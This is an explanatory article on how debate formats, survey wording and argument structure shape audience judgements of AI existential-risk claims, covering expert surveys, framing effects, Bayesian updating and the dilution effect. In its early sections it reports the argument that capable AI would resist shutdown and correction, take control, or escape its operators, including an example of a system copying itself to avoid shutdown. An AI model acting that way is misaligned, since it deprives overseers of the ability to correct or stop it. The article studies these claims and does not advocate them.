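# How debate formats and argument structure affect audience judgement of AI risk claims

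## What audiences are asked to judge, and how a change of mind is measured

An AI risk claim is a claim that advanced artificial intelligence may cause human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or another large-scale catastrophe. Researchers, company executives and campaigners make such claims publicly in books, talks, podcasts and debates, where critics also answer them. Besides the content, listeners' conclusions may be affected by the number of arguments, the weakness of the worst one, the presence of objections, and the choice of a debate over a lecture. Psychologists have studied these features of persuasion for decades, mostly on other subjects. Few studies use AI risk arguments, and most of those are small. Interpreting either kind of study requires knowing what claim people judged and what the researchers counted as a change of mind.

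### The basic case

Most versions of the case share a skeleton. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, laid it out in three steps before looking for holes in it ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future):

1. If people build AI systems more capable than humans, those systems will probably be goal-directed, meaning that they act to bring about particular outcomes.
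2. Those outcomes will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems could take control of it from humans.

The main reason to expect goal-directed systems is economic, because a system that can plan for itself saves its owner the work of planning. Training might also produce such systems unintentionally.

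In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) use the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat, to explain how an AI system could end up with bad goals. People are poor at stating everything they care about, and a very capable system might carry out a flawed instruction to the letter. The other half of the worry is instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. A system cannot finish its task once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown. It also has reasons to acquire resources and to keep its goal unchanged. On this account, the system would resist when its makers noticed the mistake and tried to correct it.

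Grace allows that AI systems could take control quickly or slowly. They might improve their own design, with each improvement speeding up the next, until they far outstrip people. Or they might gradually gather money and influence simply because they are better than people at doing so.

In the misuse argument, people deliberately cause a catastrophe with expertise from AI, even if the AI has no wayward goals of its own. Swoboda and colleagues cite researchers who repurposed a drug-discovery AI system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Similar tools might help a small group make a pathogen deadlier than any in nature.

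### The main replies

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, reduces the case for existential risk from AI to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject one of these premises, and the paper describes four main ways to do so.

One way humanity might avoid an AI disaster is a technical plateau, in which the science proves too hard. Intelligence may be a bundle of separate abilities that never add up to a general "superintelligence". Cappelen and his co-authors respond that the field is attracting a great deal of talent and money, and that even systems of roughly human ability might be dangerous enough. Another way is a ban. The psychologist Steven Pinker said of an imagined doomsday computer, "don't build one." But every country and company would have to agree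 to a ban, while each stands to gain from carrying on.

The third way is alignment, in which powerful systems arrive but their goals give them no reason to destroy anyone. Much of the serious disagreement is about this possibility. Grace argues that an AI system's values need only be close enough to human ones, since people's values also differ from one another, and nobody knows how close is enough. She also doubts that useful systems have to pursue goals relentlessly. A household robot could tidy reliably using a huge stock of reflexes, without ever looking for new ways to make the house tidier. In *Defending Alignment*, a reply to Cappelen and his co-authors, Svarc points out that conflict does not entail destruction. Nation-states favour some people over others and clash with one another, but that alone does not show that they will end humanity. He adds that instrumental convergence implies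 only that some power is useful for most goals, not how much power a system would seek or how far it would sacrifice its other aims to get it.

The last way is oversight, in which people detect dangerous systems and disable them. Eric Schmidt, formerly the head of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans would not notice what was happening and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a system far better than people at planning and persuasion would probably see this coming. (Schmidt has since voiced concern about existential risk himself, mainly from misuse.)

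Two other replies common in the press concern priorities rather than whether the claim is true. Critics who make the distraction argument say that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Others argue that any AI disaster would stem from human carelessness or malice, so society should work on those and spend little on takeover scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues find both replies unconvincing, though one of the group works at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a pause in AI development. A listener could accept the distraction argument, vote against a motion on AI risk because of it, and still think extinction as likely as before.

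Cappelen and his co-authors also say openly that they chose their format partly because it shifts the burden of proof. When a speaker tells a story of humanity's destruction, the natural response is to call it speculative. If the speaker instead asks how humanity survives, the sceptic has to supply a story, which may be just as speculative. This shift is also a prediction about audiences that an experiment could test.

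### Why such claims are hard to judge

According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), estimates of AI risk rest on theoretical argument and expert judgement about events that have never occurred, and there is no standard method for making them. By contrast, people can estimate the danger of flying by counting crashes.

Deferring to experts does not help listeners much either, because they must first choose which experts to follow. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun both pioneered the neural networks behind current AI, but their assessments of the risk differ so much that, as Swoboda and colleagues observe, at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

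Nobody can settle claims about AI risk by waiting to see what happens. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates a probability for the period up to 2070, while Cappelen and his co-authors have a few thousand years in mind. A decade without catastrophe would be very weak evidence against either view, and if the catastrophe came, nobody would be left to check who was right. The two sides also disagree about whether the claim is testable. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the premises of public figures who differ about AI risk, traces one dispute partly to this question. One party calls the arguments for AI risk unfalsifiable, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of their best-known proponents, describes a concrete scenario in which an AI system escapes its operators.

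The meaning of "existential risk" also varies. Swoboda and colleagues propose using the term only for extinction. Cappelen and his co-authors also include a drastic, lasting fall in population and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but exclude AI rule that leaves people free in their private lives. Two listeners who answer "10%" and "30%" may therefore differ only in how they define the term.

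### Credence, evidence and the shape of an argument

A person's credence in a claim is the probability they assign to it. In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith put his credence in an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%. People in AI circles often call this number "P(doom)".

A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly a piece of evidence should move a credence. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that an AI system in a safety test copies itself to another computer to avoid shutdown, and that this result is three times as probable in a world headed for an AI catastrophe as in a world that is not. The likelihood ratio is then 3, and the rule for using it is

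posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

A listener who starts with a credence of 10% has odds of 1 to 9. Evidence that triples those odds raises them to 3 to 9, or 25%. The same evidence moves a listener who starts at 90% from odds of 9 to 1 to odds of 27 to 1, or about 96%. Both have responded correctly, one by fifteen points and the other by six. A study that reports only the average movement in percentage points can therefore make an argument look weak because its audience was already convinced.

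Hearing an argument can count as evidence too. How much it should count depends on how easily someone could have produced an equally good-sounding argument for a false claim. If a skilled speaker is free to choose the material, the likelihood ratio of hearing an impressive speech may be close to 1.

Independent arguments each support the conclusion alone, so the conclusion can still stand if one of them fails. The misuse argument and the argument from misaligned goals are independent, because proof that AI systems will never resist shutdown would not rule out someone using one to make a pathogen. Linked premises must all be true for the argument to work. Grace's three steps are linked, because a system with terrible goals but no means of taking control would not cause the catastrophe. A good objection to one linked premise defeats the whole argument, although the conclusion may still be true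 for some other reason. Speakers seldom say which structure they are using, so listeners have to work it out.

### Compelling, moving, correct

Studies of persuasion often run together three questions that can have different answers.

The easiest question to ask an audience is whether they found the argument compelling, as the research group AI Impacts did when it polled readers on its list of arguments. Different people may be rating the argument's logic, its delivery or how worried it made them. A reader who has known an argument for years may also rate it highly without changing their mind, because they had already taken it into account.

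Whether an argument changed people's credence is a separate question. Answering it requires a numerical credence from the same person, or from comparable people, with and without the argument. Credence can also change for no good reason, for instance because the speaker was likeable.

Nobody can directly measure whether people's judgements of AI risk claims became more accurate, which is what a careful reasoner most wants to know. Researchers can instead ask for forecasts about AI that resolve within a year or two, test whether people can restate the argument correctly, or study the same format on a subject with known answers. They can also check for coherence, since a person who gives extinction a 10% chance by 2050 and a 5% chance by 2100 has made a mistake whatever happens. None of these comes very close to measuring accuracy about AI risk. For example, someone might forecast next year's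 AI progress well and be badly wrong about extinction.

### How studies measure a change of mind

In a pre/post design, researchers ask the same people the same question before and after they hear the arguments. Researchers can then compare each person's two answers to see who changed their mind and by how much. But the measured change also includes the effects of other influences, such as having more time to think or being asked the question twice.

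A control group deals with much of this. Researchers randomly assign people to receive either the argument or an irrelevant message of similar length. If average credence rises by six points in the argument group and two in the control group, the argument accounts for roughly four of the six points.

Demand effects, where participants change their answers because they sense what the researcher or speaker wants, are harder to remove. Someone who answers on a slider, reads a page about AI catastrophe, and sees the same slider again five minutes later can guess which way the researcher expects the answer to move. A control group that reads about gardening doesn't feel the same pressure, so comparing the two groups does not cancel the effect. To reduce it, researchers can ask some groups only after the reading, hide the question among unrelated ones, or ask again a few weeks later. They can also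 give another group an argument for the opposite conclusion and see whether people move just as readily in that direction.

People who buy a ticket for a debate on AI, or who read a forum on AI safety, have selected themselves, and many will already know the arguments. Their responses are a poor guide to how people new to the subject would respond. Much of the wider public is already concerned about AI, however. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of US adults released on 30 September, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. More of them worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%). These answers don't show how likely respondents think extinction is, since a person can be very concerned about a 2% chance of it.

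Live debates usually report an audience vote, as the Munk Debates in Toronto did for their 2023 debate on AI risk. The headline figure is the net swing, the change in one side's share of the vote. Suppose 100 people vote on whether advanced AI threatens human survival, and the yes votes rise from 60 before the debate to 63 afterwards, a net swing of three points. Three people may have switched to yes while everyone else stayed put, or 20 may have switched from yes to no while 23 switched the other way. Organisers can distinguish these cases only if they link each person's two ballots. Even linked ballots record only which side each person chose, so they don't show how far anyone's view moved. A listener whose estimate of the probability of such a threat rises from 5% to 45% may vote no both times, while another may switch sides after moving from 49% to 51%.

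## How the wording and the answer scale change the stated risk

People's estimates of the risk from AI depend on how they are asked, even before they hear any argument. Some changes of wording, such as adding a deadline, should affect the answer because they change the claim. Others, such as asking for "1 in 50" instead of "2%", leave the claim the same and should not affect the answer. In the AI surveys discussed here, mostly of researchers in the field, both kinds of change affect the answers, and not always in the direction that logic requires.

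### Three wordings in one survey

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. They invited researchers who had published the year before in one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 (about 15%) took part. Nearly all participants answered one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction. Each question began "What probability do you put on" and named the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The stated cause varied, and one version had a time limit.

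| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", with "within the next 100 years" added | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI systems is only one way AI advances could cause extinction; deliberate misuse is another. Extinction from loss of control therefore can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave higher numbers. The gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2022 edition had the same pattern in much smaller groups, with means of 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for AI advances in general. Naming a mechanism may make the outcome easier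 to imagine. Nobody saw both wordings, so the inconsistency is between the groups and not within any one person's answers.

The medians make this effect look bigger than it is. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% until half the group says 10% or more, and then it jumps. Here the median doubled because 51% of people gave an answer of 10% or more, instead of 47%. The choice of average changes the result even more. The answers to the first wording can fairly be reported as 5% (the median) or 16% (the mean), because a minority of very high answers pulls up the mean.

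The same jump appeared in the newest edition, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, the analysis covered 1,580 respondents, and the median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with about 47% when the 2023 answers are pooled the same way. Researchers may well have become more worried, but a headline saying their estimate had doubled would badly overstate the change. The response rate had also dropped to 10%.

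Questions about dates produced much larger effects. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 50% point was 17 years away when respondents were given the probability and asked for the number of years, but 34 years away when they were given the years and asked for probabilities. The combined forecast was 2047, compared with 2116 for the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues do not know why these forecasts differ, but the two questions differed in other ways too. Respondents forecast the automation of several specific jobs before they came to all occupations, and only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

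### The objection that the questions themselves are alarmist

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He said almost any result from those questions could be used to support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents had analysed the risks carefully. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part but later regretted it, partly because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

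Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that someone should run at least one survey to find out. She gave a fuller defence in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, noting that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Respondents who had given little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5%.

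These are good answers to the charge that worried researchers were more likely to take part. Dietterich complained instead that the questions would influence whoever read them. But the assumption he disliked is in a separate item, not in the three extinction questions. That item asked respondents to suppose that such machines will exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst outcome was 9%, well below the mean for any of the extinction questions, so there is little sign that the assumption inflated the answers. Van Erven's complaint has a similar problem, because the wording that came closest to naming a mechanism got the highest estimates.

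Dietterich's doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer, and AI Impacts largely concedes it. The FAQ calls the forecasts rough estimates and lists their inconsistency across framings first among the survey's weaknesses.

AI researchers appear much less concerned about extinction when asked an open question. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a team at University College London describes asking more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk as their main worry, according to Portfolio. A researcher could give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation, so the two surveys don't conflict. Together, they show that many researchers who give extinction a substantial probability when asked would not have raised the subject themselves.

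### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found the largest effect of this kind. It asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, participants from the same sample first read examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that answers in the two formats differed by nearly six orders of magnitude. That is close to a factor of a million, which would lower 2% to something like one in tens of millions.

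An argument could justify such a fall only if its likelihood ratio were close to one in a million, and the lightning example contains no information about AI.

The cause of the drop is unclear because the institute added the examples and replaced percentages with odds at the same time. In the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader suggested that the change of format alone would be enough, because people mostly see odds used for rare events such as lottery wins, and percentages used for elections and other events that could easily go either way. A chance of 0.1% would therefore sound low, while 1 in 1,000, the same chance, would sound high. Another commenter called the result strong evidence of anchoring, the tendency for people's answers to move toward numbers they have just seen. This commenter added that a percentage scale would draw answers into the range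 from 1 to 99, just as examples of rare events draw them down.

AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that the researchers in the expert survey also said 5% when they meant something far smaller. Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% but who feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1. Many respondents also entered 10% or 50%, which are even harder to explain as attempts to express a tiny number. Researchers who had thought a great deal about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers, although they should have had more chances to notice such a mistake. The FAQ adds that the institute's result has been seen only once, and that nobody has shown that answers in odds are more reliable.

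That defence is fairly convincing for AI researchers, though nobody appears to have tried the odds format on them. It is much less convincing for the general public. A person who answers 2% implies that extinction from AI is 6,000 times as likely as the lightning death in the example, but may never have considered whether they believe that. Many people probably have a vague sense that extinction is unlikely, and the format turns it into a number.

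The format can also change how groups compare. The graduates' answer in percentages, 2%, fell between the medians the institute found in 2022 for AI experts (3%) and for superforecasters (0.38%), who have an exceptional record of predicting events. The graduates' answer in odds would make them look far less worried than either group.

### Partition dependence

The categories a question offers also influence people's answers. When people are unsure, they tend to spread their probability over all the categories, as if each deserved a share, which psychologists call partition dependence. Similarly, when the categories are ranges of probability, unsure respondents look for a suitable place among them, so a scale with many low ranges draws low answers.

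Suppose researchers ask 100 people how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100, and offer one of two seven-box scales.

| Box | Scale A | Scale B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 5% | under 0.001% |
| 2 | 5–20% | 0.001–0.01% |
| 3 | 20–40% | 0.01–0.1% |
| 4 | 40–60% | 0.1–1% |
| 5 | 60–80% | 1–5% |
| 6 | 80–95% | 5–20% |
| 7 | over 95% | over 20% |

Sixty of the people have a definite credence of 3%. They tick the first box on scale A or the fifth on scale B, and both answers are correct. The other 40 feel only that extinction is "unlikely, but not absurd", so they tick the third box from the bottom on either scale. If the researchers count each answer as the midpoint of its box, the group's mean is 13.5% on scale A and 1.8% on scale B. The median hardly changes because the median person has a definite credence, but it would also have fallen sharply if the vague people had been in the majority.

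A simple formula describes the other case, in which the categories are outcomes:

stated probability = (1 − w) × credence + w × (1/n)

Here n is the number of outcomes the question offers and w is how strongly the person is drawn towards giving each outcome an equal share. Someone with a credence of 2% and a w of 0.2 will say 11.6% if the question offers two outcomes, extinction or no extinction, but 5.6% if extinction is one of five.

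This could be why the five-outcome item in the expert survey produced a mean of 9%, while the direct question about AI advances produced 16.2%. The evidence is weak, however, because the two means were much closer in 2022, at 14% and 15.7%, with the same format. The five-outcome item also made people think about good outcomes alongside bad ones, which might lower the answer for a different reason.

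### Unsafe comparisons, and why shifts are safer

Two 10% estimates can describe very different risks. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites Geoffrey Hinton's 10% chance that AI kills everyone, potentially within a decade, alongside a 10% chance from a panel of more than 270 experts. The panel was estimating the chance of an event that kills over a million people or costs over $100 billion within five years. A severe cyberattack might meet the financial threshold without killing anyone.

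The panel's own report, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also shows how much an assumption can matter. The 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk. They judged that 18 had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophe on that scale if the world carried on as usual, but only five did if people took pragmatic steps to reduce the risks. The experts were judging two different futures, so the difference is not a bias. But anyone who quotes only the first result leaves out the assumption it depends on.

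Comparisons between surveys are therefore unreliable when the outcome, deadline or assumptions differ, or even when only the answer format differs. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used the first wording from the expert survey with an audience at Harvard, but offered seven ranges instead of a blank and asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that these changes limit any comparison with the 5% from researchers in the expert survey.

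A shift measured on one fixed scale is more reliable than the stated level, because much of the distortion affects the before and after answers equally and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Suppose an argument raises the credence of the person in the formula from 2% to 12%. If the question offers two outcomes, their answer rises from 11.6% to 19.6%. If it offers five, their answer rises from 5.6% to 13.6%. The levels differ by six points between the two scales, but the answer rises by eight points on both, a little less than the true rise of ten.

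This works only if w stays the same. An argument might leave someone's credence at 2% but make them surer of it, so that w falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Their answer to the two-outcome question would then drop from 11.6% to 6.8%, and researchers would wrongly record a fall in credence. A control group would not reveal the mistake, because only the people who heard the argument became surer. Researchers could check for it by randomly assigning half the audience to each format. A real change in credence would move both answers by the same amount, while the change in w would lower the two-outcome answer by 4.8 points and the five-outcome answer by only 1.8. Wide ranges can also hide a real change, as a yes-or-no vote can.

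## Several separate arguments for one conclusion: does a weak one hurt?

Advocates of an AI risk claim rarely rely on one argument. The same talk may cover misaligned goals, misuse by terrorists and the worries of famous scientists, and listeners will find some of these much better than others. In several experiments, a strong argument persuaded people less when weak ones accompanied it, even though the failure of a weak argument does not refute a separate strong one. Most of those experiments were small and were not about AI, and the one set of studies that did cover AI policy gave mixed results.

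### Adding, averaging and absorbing

Listeners who add become more confident in the conclusion with each supporting argument. Listeners who average judge the arguments by their mean strength, so a weak one makes the whole case less persuasive. Listeners who absorb count only the strongest argument. The dilution effect is the loss of persuasion when weak or irrelevant material accompanies strong material. Averaging would produce this effect, but so would other ways of thinking.

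A listener should add independent pieces of evidence together, which means multiplying the prior odds by each likelihood ratio in turn. Suppose a listener starts with a credence of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A strong argument with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31%. A second, weak argument with a ratio of 1.2 should raise them to 4.8 to 9, or about 35%. A listener who instead averages the two ratios, using the geometric mean because ratios combine by multiplication, gets 2.19 and ends near 20%. For this listener, adding the weak argument lowers credence by eleven points even though the argument supports the claim. The gap between adding and averaging widens with each additional weak argument.

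| Rule | Strong argument alone | With one weak argument | With four weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 31% | 35% | 48% |
| Absorbing | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Averaging | 31% | 20% | 15% |

Arguments that each support the conclusion on their own can still share evidence or assumptions, and multiplying their ratios then counts the shared part twice. For instance, the arguments from misuse and from misaligned goals both assume that AI will become very capable.

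### What "weak" means in the experiments

In much of the early research, students judged whether their university should introduce comprehensive exams. For *Argument Integration and Attitude Change* (1996), Friedrich, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues wrote messages in favour of such exams and varied the number of strong arguments, the number of weak ones, and how much the issue mattered to the reader. The weak arguments reduced attitude change. The thoughts readers listed suggested that they had combined favourable reactions to some arguments with unfavourable reactions to others.

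This result does not show that people average, because the weak arguments used in this tradition can be evidence against the conclusion. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) explains that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, whose exam materials many later studies borrowed, called a message weak if it made readers think mostly unfavourable thoughts. One of their weak arguments compared requiring the exams only of graduate students to racial discrimination. If a reader gives that argument a likelihood ratio of 0.8, adding it correctly takes them from 31% down to 26%.

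Two follow-up experiments in *Suppressive Influence of Weak Arguments in Mixed-Quality Messages* (Friedrich and Smith, 1998) supported this explanation. A message containing only weak arguments led readers to reject positions they had previously held. Putting the weak arguments first did not change how readers rated the quality of the arguments. The weak arguments apparently reduced agreement directly, without making the strong ones look worse.

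Researchers can separate the two explanations by giving some people the weak argument alone and others no argument. If people average, a mildly favourable argument should raise their credence when they hear it alone and lower their credence only when they hear it after a stronger one. If they take the argument as evidence against the claim, it should lower their credence in both cases.

### Minor but genuine reasons

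*“Top 10” reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) tested reasons that were minor but relevant, rather than absurd. For example, a list of reasons to quit smoking included both a lower risk of heart attack and better-smelling clothes. Real "top 10" lists worked better when they were shortened to only the best reasons.

| Subject | People who judged the lists | Answer on a 1–7 scale | Best reasons only | All ten |
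|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting smoking | 34 smokers | Inclination to quit | 5.36 | 3.90 |
| Voting | 107 students | Likelihood of voting | 6.25 | 5.54 |
| Attending the University of Michigan | 223 online participants | How convincing the advertisement was | 4.48 | 4.01 |

In a fourth study, of 54 students, the long list of reasons to exercise put off only those who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much people enjoy thinking things through. Their average intention to exercise was 4.99 after three reasons and 3.66 after ten. Low scorers' average was slightly higher after ten, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

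People who write such lists do not seem to expect this. When Weaver and colleagues asked another 34 people to choose the more persuasive smoking campaign, 88% picked the one with all ten reasons. The researchers call this mismatch the Presenter's Paradox, in which audiences average the strength of reasons that presenters expect to add up.

The evidence is weaker than four positive results in four studies suggest. The p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the shorter list had no effect) is between 0.03 and 0.05 for each difference in the table and for the high scorers in the exercise study. If the effect were real and the studies were large enough to detect it reliably, some of the p-values should be much smaller. Another problem is that one of the smoking questions asked how serious "these consequences" were, so a reader who had just seen heart attacks and smelly clothes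 in the same list could reasonably average them and give a lower answer. The question about quitting avoids this problem, but only 34 smokers answered it.

### Moderate arguments help, very weak ones hurt

In *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch (2024) ran four experiments in Germany in which a fictitious politician or hospital spokesperson argued for a proposal. Some participants read one strong argument, and others read it with three or four weaker ones. All participants then rated the proposal from 1 to 5.

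| Proposal | People | Strong argument alone | With weak arguments | With moderate arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renovating a cultural centre | 153 | 3.88 | | 4.22 |
| Rerouting a railway | 172 | 3.75 | 3.47 | |
| Renovating a swimming pool | 118 | 4.32 | 4.04 | |
| Annual health check | 123 | 3.56 | 3.11 | 4.07 |

For the cultural centre, the strong argument was that better insulation and heating would cut energy use. The researchers intended the extra arguments, which included a brighter hall and new terrace tiles, to be weak, but readers rated their strength slightly above the middle of the scale, and they helped. For the railway, the strong argument was a journey half an hour shorter, and the extra arguments about a quieter, smoother ride hurt. Obermaier and Koch suspected that the difference lay in how weak the extra arguments seemed, and they tested this directly in the health-check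 experiment. The arguments that helped included a chance to get advice on diet, which students in a pretest had judged moderately strong, while those that hurt included a free video about cholesterol and a break from one's daily routine.

Averaging does not explain the health-check result. The moderate arguments were weaker than the strong one, so they should have lowered the average, yet support rose by half a point. The drop in the railway experiment is also smaller than simple averaging predicts. The three weak arguments alone produced a rating of 2.70, so giving all four arguments equal weight would put the combined rating near 2.96, well below the 3.47 that readers gave. A better explanation of these four experiments is that people add up the arguments and count a poor enough one against the proposal. The main evidence against this explanation is Weaver and colleagues' smoking study,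 because people in it rated even the lesser reasons 5.8 out of 7 for seriousness.

None of the four experiments had a group that read no argument, so they do not show whether the weak arguments would have lowered support by themselves. Readers may also have responded to the proposal rather than the quality of the reasoning. The swimming pool article put the cost at 240,000 euros. People who read only about the new heating system could assume that it would take most of the money. The others learned that some of the money would pay for removing scratches from tiles, which gave them a sensible reason to like the project less. Arguments about whether AI will cause a catastrophe don't have this problem, since they don't describe how a budget would be spent.

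If averaging is a habit of attention, speakers might be able to prevent it. *Does less persuade more?* (Schulz) tested this with 279 people in five groups. The control group read one strong argument. The other groups read it alongside four weak ones, with instructions and layouts meant to encourage them to add, average or absorb the arguments. Overall, the weak arguments reduced persuasion, but when the presentation drew attention to the strongest argument, the study found no difference from the strong argument alone. With about 56 people per group, though, the experiment would miss an effect as large as the one in the swimming pool study nearly half the time.

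However, adding material does not generally make a case less persuasive. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found that readers who expected a later discussion of the topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two. A much larger study of political persuasion by AI systems, with nearly 77,000 British participants according to The Decoder, found that the systems persuaded people by supplying a lot of information, even when some of it was false. Weak arguments seem to dilute a case only when the audience finds them noticeably poor.

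### The test on AI regulation

The preprint *When Less is More* comes closest to testing dilution on AI risk arguments. It measured how far people's attitudes shifted after they read a strong argument, either alone or with a weak one, on topics that included legal reasoning and AI regulation. In the first of three studies, adding the weak argument appeared to reduce persuasion, a result the preprint calls only "promising". The second study failed to replicate it. In the third, the arguments were less persuasive overall when the weak one opposed the reader's initial position.

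The abstract does not include sample sizes or identify which topics each study covered. The AI topic could belong to the initial finding, the failed replication, the narrower result, or more than one of them. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the preprint as proof either that weak arguments dilute the case for AI regulation or that they do not.

A failed replication can mean little if it had few participants. The swimming pool experiment found a difference of 0.39 standard deviations with 118 people. If that were the true effect, a repeat of the same size would miss it about 44% of the time under the usual two-sided test. An AI study with a few dozen people in each group could easily miss a real dilution effect. If a study with a thousand people in each group found no effect, that would be strong evidence that any effect was much smaller than in the pool experiment.

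The third result is plausible but needs a replication of its own. Suppose someone who opposes AI regulation reads that AI could help terrorists make a pathogen, and then that regulation would make AI companies more polite. The second argument gives them an easy reason to dismiss the case. Someone who already favours regulation can ignore that argument, because they were not relying on it. Dilution would then weaken the case most among sceptics, whom advocates most need to persuade. But researchers who find no overall effect can usually divide their participants in several ways, such as by topic or initial opinion. With five independent comparisons, the chance that at least one crosses the usual 5% significance threshold by luck is 23%. The third study is good evidence only if the researchers chose this condition before they saw the data.

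Even a solid result about regulation would not show how people judge an AI risk claim. Someone can become less keen on regulation because a speaker claimed a silly benefit for it, and still think an AI catastrophe is just as likely.

### What people report from conversations about AI

In *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, a writer named Ronny claims that people judge a conclusion by the average reasonableness of the arguments for it, rather than by their sum or by the best one. The post presents this as something its contributors have noticed in practice. Ronny says the claim is about AI risk, and argues that if concern about AI became a popular movement, the average argument for it would get much worse and the movement's opponents would start to look more reasonable. He then revises the claim, suggesting that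 people probably judge by the worst argument, or by the best if they like the speaker.

One contributor gives an example from conversations about how soon very capable AI will arrive. When people ask why he expects it soon, he lists his reasons from most to least important, and often feels he should have stopped after two. Listeners focus on the first dubious point, and if he can't persuade them of it, they reject the rest. He has seen this even with people who seemed friendly and curious.

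These are recollections from people who already had the theory in mind, and nobody asked the listeners for a credence before and after. Another commenter suggests the listeners were just nitpicking. Criticising a sketchy claim is more tempting than saying "I basically agree", so a conversation can dwell on the weakest argument even though the strongest has changed the listener's mind. The first contributor accepts that this happens, but thinks that in some cases people really did form their overall view by averaging. Someone else says neither they nor the people they regularly talk to reason this way.

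Another comment proposes that people do add arguments together, but stop listening once the running total drops below some level of plausibility. A weak argument would then do most of its damage at the beginning and almost none at the end. Friedrich and Smith found no such order effect, but their readers had a complete message in front of them, whereas a podcast listener who hears a silly argument in the first minute can stop listening.

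### When a weak argument should lower credence

Some dilution is plainly an error. In an earlier experiment that Weaver and colleagues describe, people rated a scholarship of $1,750 plus a $15 book voucher as less generous than $1,750 alone. Temple Law School cites research by Sivanathan and Kakkar showing a similar problem in drug advertisements, where listing minor side effects alongside serious ones dilutes the warning. An extra side effect cannot make a drug safer, and mentioning spam emails after human extinction in a talk does not make the danger described any smaller.

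With arguments, though, listeners also learn from which ones the speaker chose to give. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, showed 95 students a university application from a would-be mathematician called James. When his maths teacher wrote only that James was punctual and tried to look smart, ratings of his suitability fell. The same remark from a tutor who hardly knew him had no reliable effect. The students' response was reasonable, because a maths teacher would know if James was good at maths and would want to say so, and leaving it out suggests that he was not.

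The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a well-informed advocate has one minute to argue that AI may cause human extinction, and says only that many people are worried about it. That evidence alone might have a likelihood ratio of 1.2. But the listener may also think there is a 30% chance that such an advocate would have no better argument if the claim is true, and a 60% chance if it is false. The lack of a better argument then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.6, so a credence of 10% should fall to about 6%.

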